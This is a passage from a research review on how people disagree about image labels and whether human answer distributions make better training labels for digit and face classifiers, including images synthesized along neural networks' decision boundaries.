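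The improvement under the single-step attack may also come partly from a known flaw in such tests. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) found that combining adversarial training with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the stored label to the others, can disable an attack and make a network look more robust than it is. Human distributions soften the labels in a similar way, although these networks had no adversarial training. Overstated robustness was common at the time. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) retested published defences with AutoAttack, a set of attack programs, and one of those programs alone found lower robust accuracy than reported in 45 of 49 cases.

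### Does the distribution make a better training label?

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when people have good reasons to disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct label and the majority answer distorts it. They tested this on 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H, oversampling the disputed ones. They trained a small classifier on either the distributions or the majority labels, using features from a larger network that they kept fixed.

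The two versions were about equally accurate, at 78.1% with distributions and 78.5% with majority labels, but the KL divergence from people's answers was lower with distributions (0.406, compared with 0.596). Singh and colleagues also measured the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty about a photograph and people's disagreement about it, which rose from 0.353 with majority labels to 0.493 with distributions. This result is more persuasive, because a model could lower its KL divergence by becoming less confident about every photograph, without getting better at identifying the ones people dispute.

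All of those photographs were unaltered. The most recent evidence on artificial images comes from *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026). Pavlovic and colleagues used digits that other researchers had made by blending a network's internal codes for two different digits. Each blended digit came with a model-generated distribution of labels. They recruited 480 people to relabel some of these and some ordinary MNIST digits, with an average of six people per image.

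Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. In the main version of the distribution, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". Answering "no" to all ten digits counted as labelling the image a non-digit. People's majority label differed from the original label for about 33% of the blended digits and 3% of the MNIST digits.

The next table shows how LeNet, a small convolutional network, performed on blended digits after training on each kind of label. Accuracy is the share of images to which LeNet gave people's majority label. An image is "disputed" if people did not all give it the same label.

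| Training label | Accuracy, unanimous | Accuracy, disputed | KL divergence, unanimous | KL divergence, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's distribution | 77.7% | 56.3% | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| People's majority | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| People's distribution | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Collecting more answers can both correct a wrong label and record disagreement, and earlier studies often did not separate these two changes. Pavlovic and colleagues separated them by including the condition in the middle row. On unanimous images, most of the gain in accuracy came from correcting the label. On disputed images, keeping the distribution of answers nearly halved the KL divergence even after the label was corrected. Using a distribution is not enough by itself, since the model's distributions (first row) gave the worst results in every column.

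In a slightly different network, the correlation between the model's confidence and the share of people who were unsure was −0.72 after training on people's distributions, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the model's distributions. Training on human distributions therefore brings small models closer to people on these artificial digits, mainly by making the models less confident on images that people are unsure about. We don't yet know whether it would help with adversarial images. Rauter and colleagues trained on digits altered to change people's answers, but they reduced each image's ten human answers to the most common one.

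### Digits drawn along a network's boundary

Blending two digits produces some images that people disagree about, but only as a by-product. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, deliberately searched for such images along the boundaries where neural networks switch labels, because they suspected that people switch labels in similar places.

Their program starts from noise and uses a diffusion model trained on MNIST to turn it into a digit in small steps. After each step, it also adjusts the image to suit a classifier:

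next image = denoised image − γ × (gradient of L)

The loss L is a cross-entropy that measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from a chosen target, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. In "uncertainty guidance", the target is equal probability for two digits, such as 3 and 7. In "controversial guidance", the program pushes one classifier towards answering 3 and another towards answering 7. The diffusion model keeps the result close to real handwriting. Without it, the images were so noisy that people answered almost at random.

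Wei and colleagues also ran a separate experiment in which people judged whether generated images were digits at all. They trained a network on the answers of the 276 reliable participants and used it to help steer the program away from non-digits. The final set had 20,000 images, made with five classifiers, with half from each kind of guidance.

The researchers recruited 400 people, who each labelled 500 images by choosing a digit from 0 to 9 with no time limit. They excluded 154 people who scored below 70% on ten check trials. The remaining 246 people gave 116,715 labels for 19,943 images, or about six per image.

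The entropy of the answers to each image measures disagreement. It is 0 if everyone agrees and rises as the answers spread out. About half of the images had an entropy near 0, so people mostly agreed on them. People tended to take longer to answer when an image's entropy was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between entropy and response time. Most answers took between half a second and one and a half seconds.

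For nearly 80% of the images, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two target digits. Wei and colleagues called such an image a "success" if each target also got at least 10% of the answers. With six people per image, this is a weak standard, because five votes for "3" and one for "7" are enough, and the one vote could be a careless click. If people pressed a wrong button on 5% of trials, about a quarter of clear images would get at least one wrong answer out of six.

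Carelessness is unlikely to explain everything, since random clicks would not favour pairs of digits that look alike. The success rate was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8.

The networks' uncertainty poorly predicted which of these images would divide people. For VGG, the rank correlation between the entropy of the network's outputs and the entropy of people's answers was only 0.08. The selection of images probably lowered this figure, because the program kept an image only if the classifiers it targeted were either almost evenly split or over 90% confident. After Wei and colleagues trained the network further on people's answers, the correlation on held-out images rose to 0.74. The boundaries of ordinary networks can therefore help researchers find images that divide people, but researchers need human data to predict how much people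 will disagree.

### Fitting a model to one person

Wei and colleagues next trained a separate version of each model for every participant. Training on everyone's answers had already raised prediction accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and individual training added about 5 more. Predictions improved for 241 of the 246 people, mostly on the images they disagreed about most. When the researchers used each person's model to predict everyone else's answers, the participants fell into eight clusters.

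The researchers then tried to use the individual models to make people disagree. Eighteen new participants came to a laboratory in groups of three, and each labelled about 500 digits. For every pair within a group, the program generated about 180 new images that the two people's models classified as different digits. The share of images on which the two people chose different targets rose by about 3 percentage points compared with the first set. Among the images on which they chose different targets, the share on which each person chose the digit predicted for them rose by about 12 points.

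These effects were statistically significant but small. They suggest that some differences between people carry over from one image to the next, though some of these may be differences in how people answer rather than in what they see. For example, a personal model would also better predict someone who tends to press "9" when in doubt.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, applied the method to facial expressions. They showed 1,678 generated faces for 200 milliseconds each and asked participants to choose from six emotions. After exclusions, they had 22,450 answers from 66 of the 100 participants. Training one network on these answers raised the rank correlation between its entropy and people's from 0.26 to 0.85. Individual models improved predictions by only 1 to 3.5 points. Because the faces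 were generated, there was no real person's emotion to check the labels against, so people's answers were the only standard.

### Why people disagree

The six-to-four split over the altered digit could have several causes. Some people may have clicked carelessly. The image may be ambiguous, so that the same person sees a 5 on one occasion and a 3 on another. Or six people may consistently see a 5 while the other four consistently see a 3.

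One label per person isn't enough to tell whether individuals waver between answers or consistently see different things from each other. Suppose everyone reads a digit as a 5 on 60% of viewings and as a 3 on the rest. Two people will then agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If instead 60% of people always see a 5 and the rest always see a 3, two people chosen at random will also agree 52% of the time. Showing each person the image twice separates the two cases, because people will repeat their answer only 52% of the time in the first case but always in the second.

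| Source of disagreement | Same person, shown the image again | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Careless answers | Answers change, even for clear images | Unrelated to how clear the image is |
| Image with two readings | Answer switches between the two readings | Usually low |
| Stable difference between people | Answer stays the same | Usually high on both sides |

Repeated trials of the same image need to be spaced apart, or people may remember their first answer. Confidence ratings are easier to collect, but they are weaker evidence because some people say "unsure" more readily than others, and a person may see one of two readings clearly without noticing the other. Pavlovic and colleagues treat one digit as an example of annotator noise because people disagreed about it and nobody chose "unsure". Two groups with firm but different readings would produce the same pattern, and only repeated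 trials could rule that out.

Wei and colleagues do not report showing anyone the same digit twice. Their models of individual people partly make up for this, because a model can predict a person's answers to new images only if that person is consistent in some way.

The appropriate label for an image depends on why people disagree about it. If the cause is carelessness, researchers can remove the careless answers or participants and keep the image. If the image supports two readings, the distribution of answers is a good label, and a model that gives "5" a probability of 60% describes what any one person is likely to say. If people consistently read the image differently from one another, the same 60% describes the group but no individual in it, since each person is certain of one digit or the other. Matching individual answers would require a model that takes the viewer's identity as an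 input.
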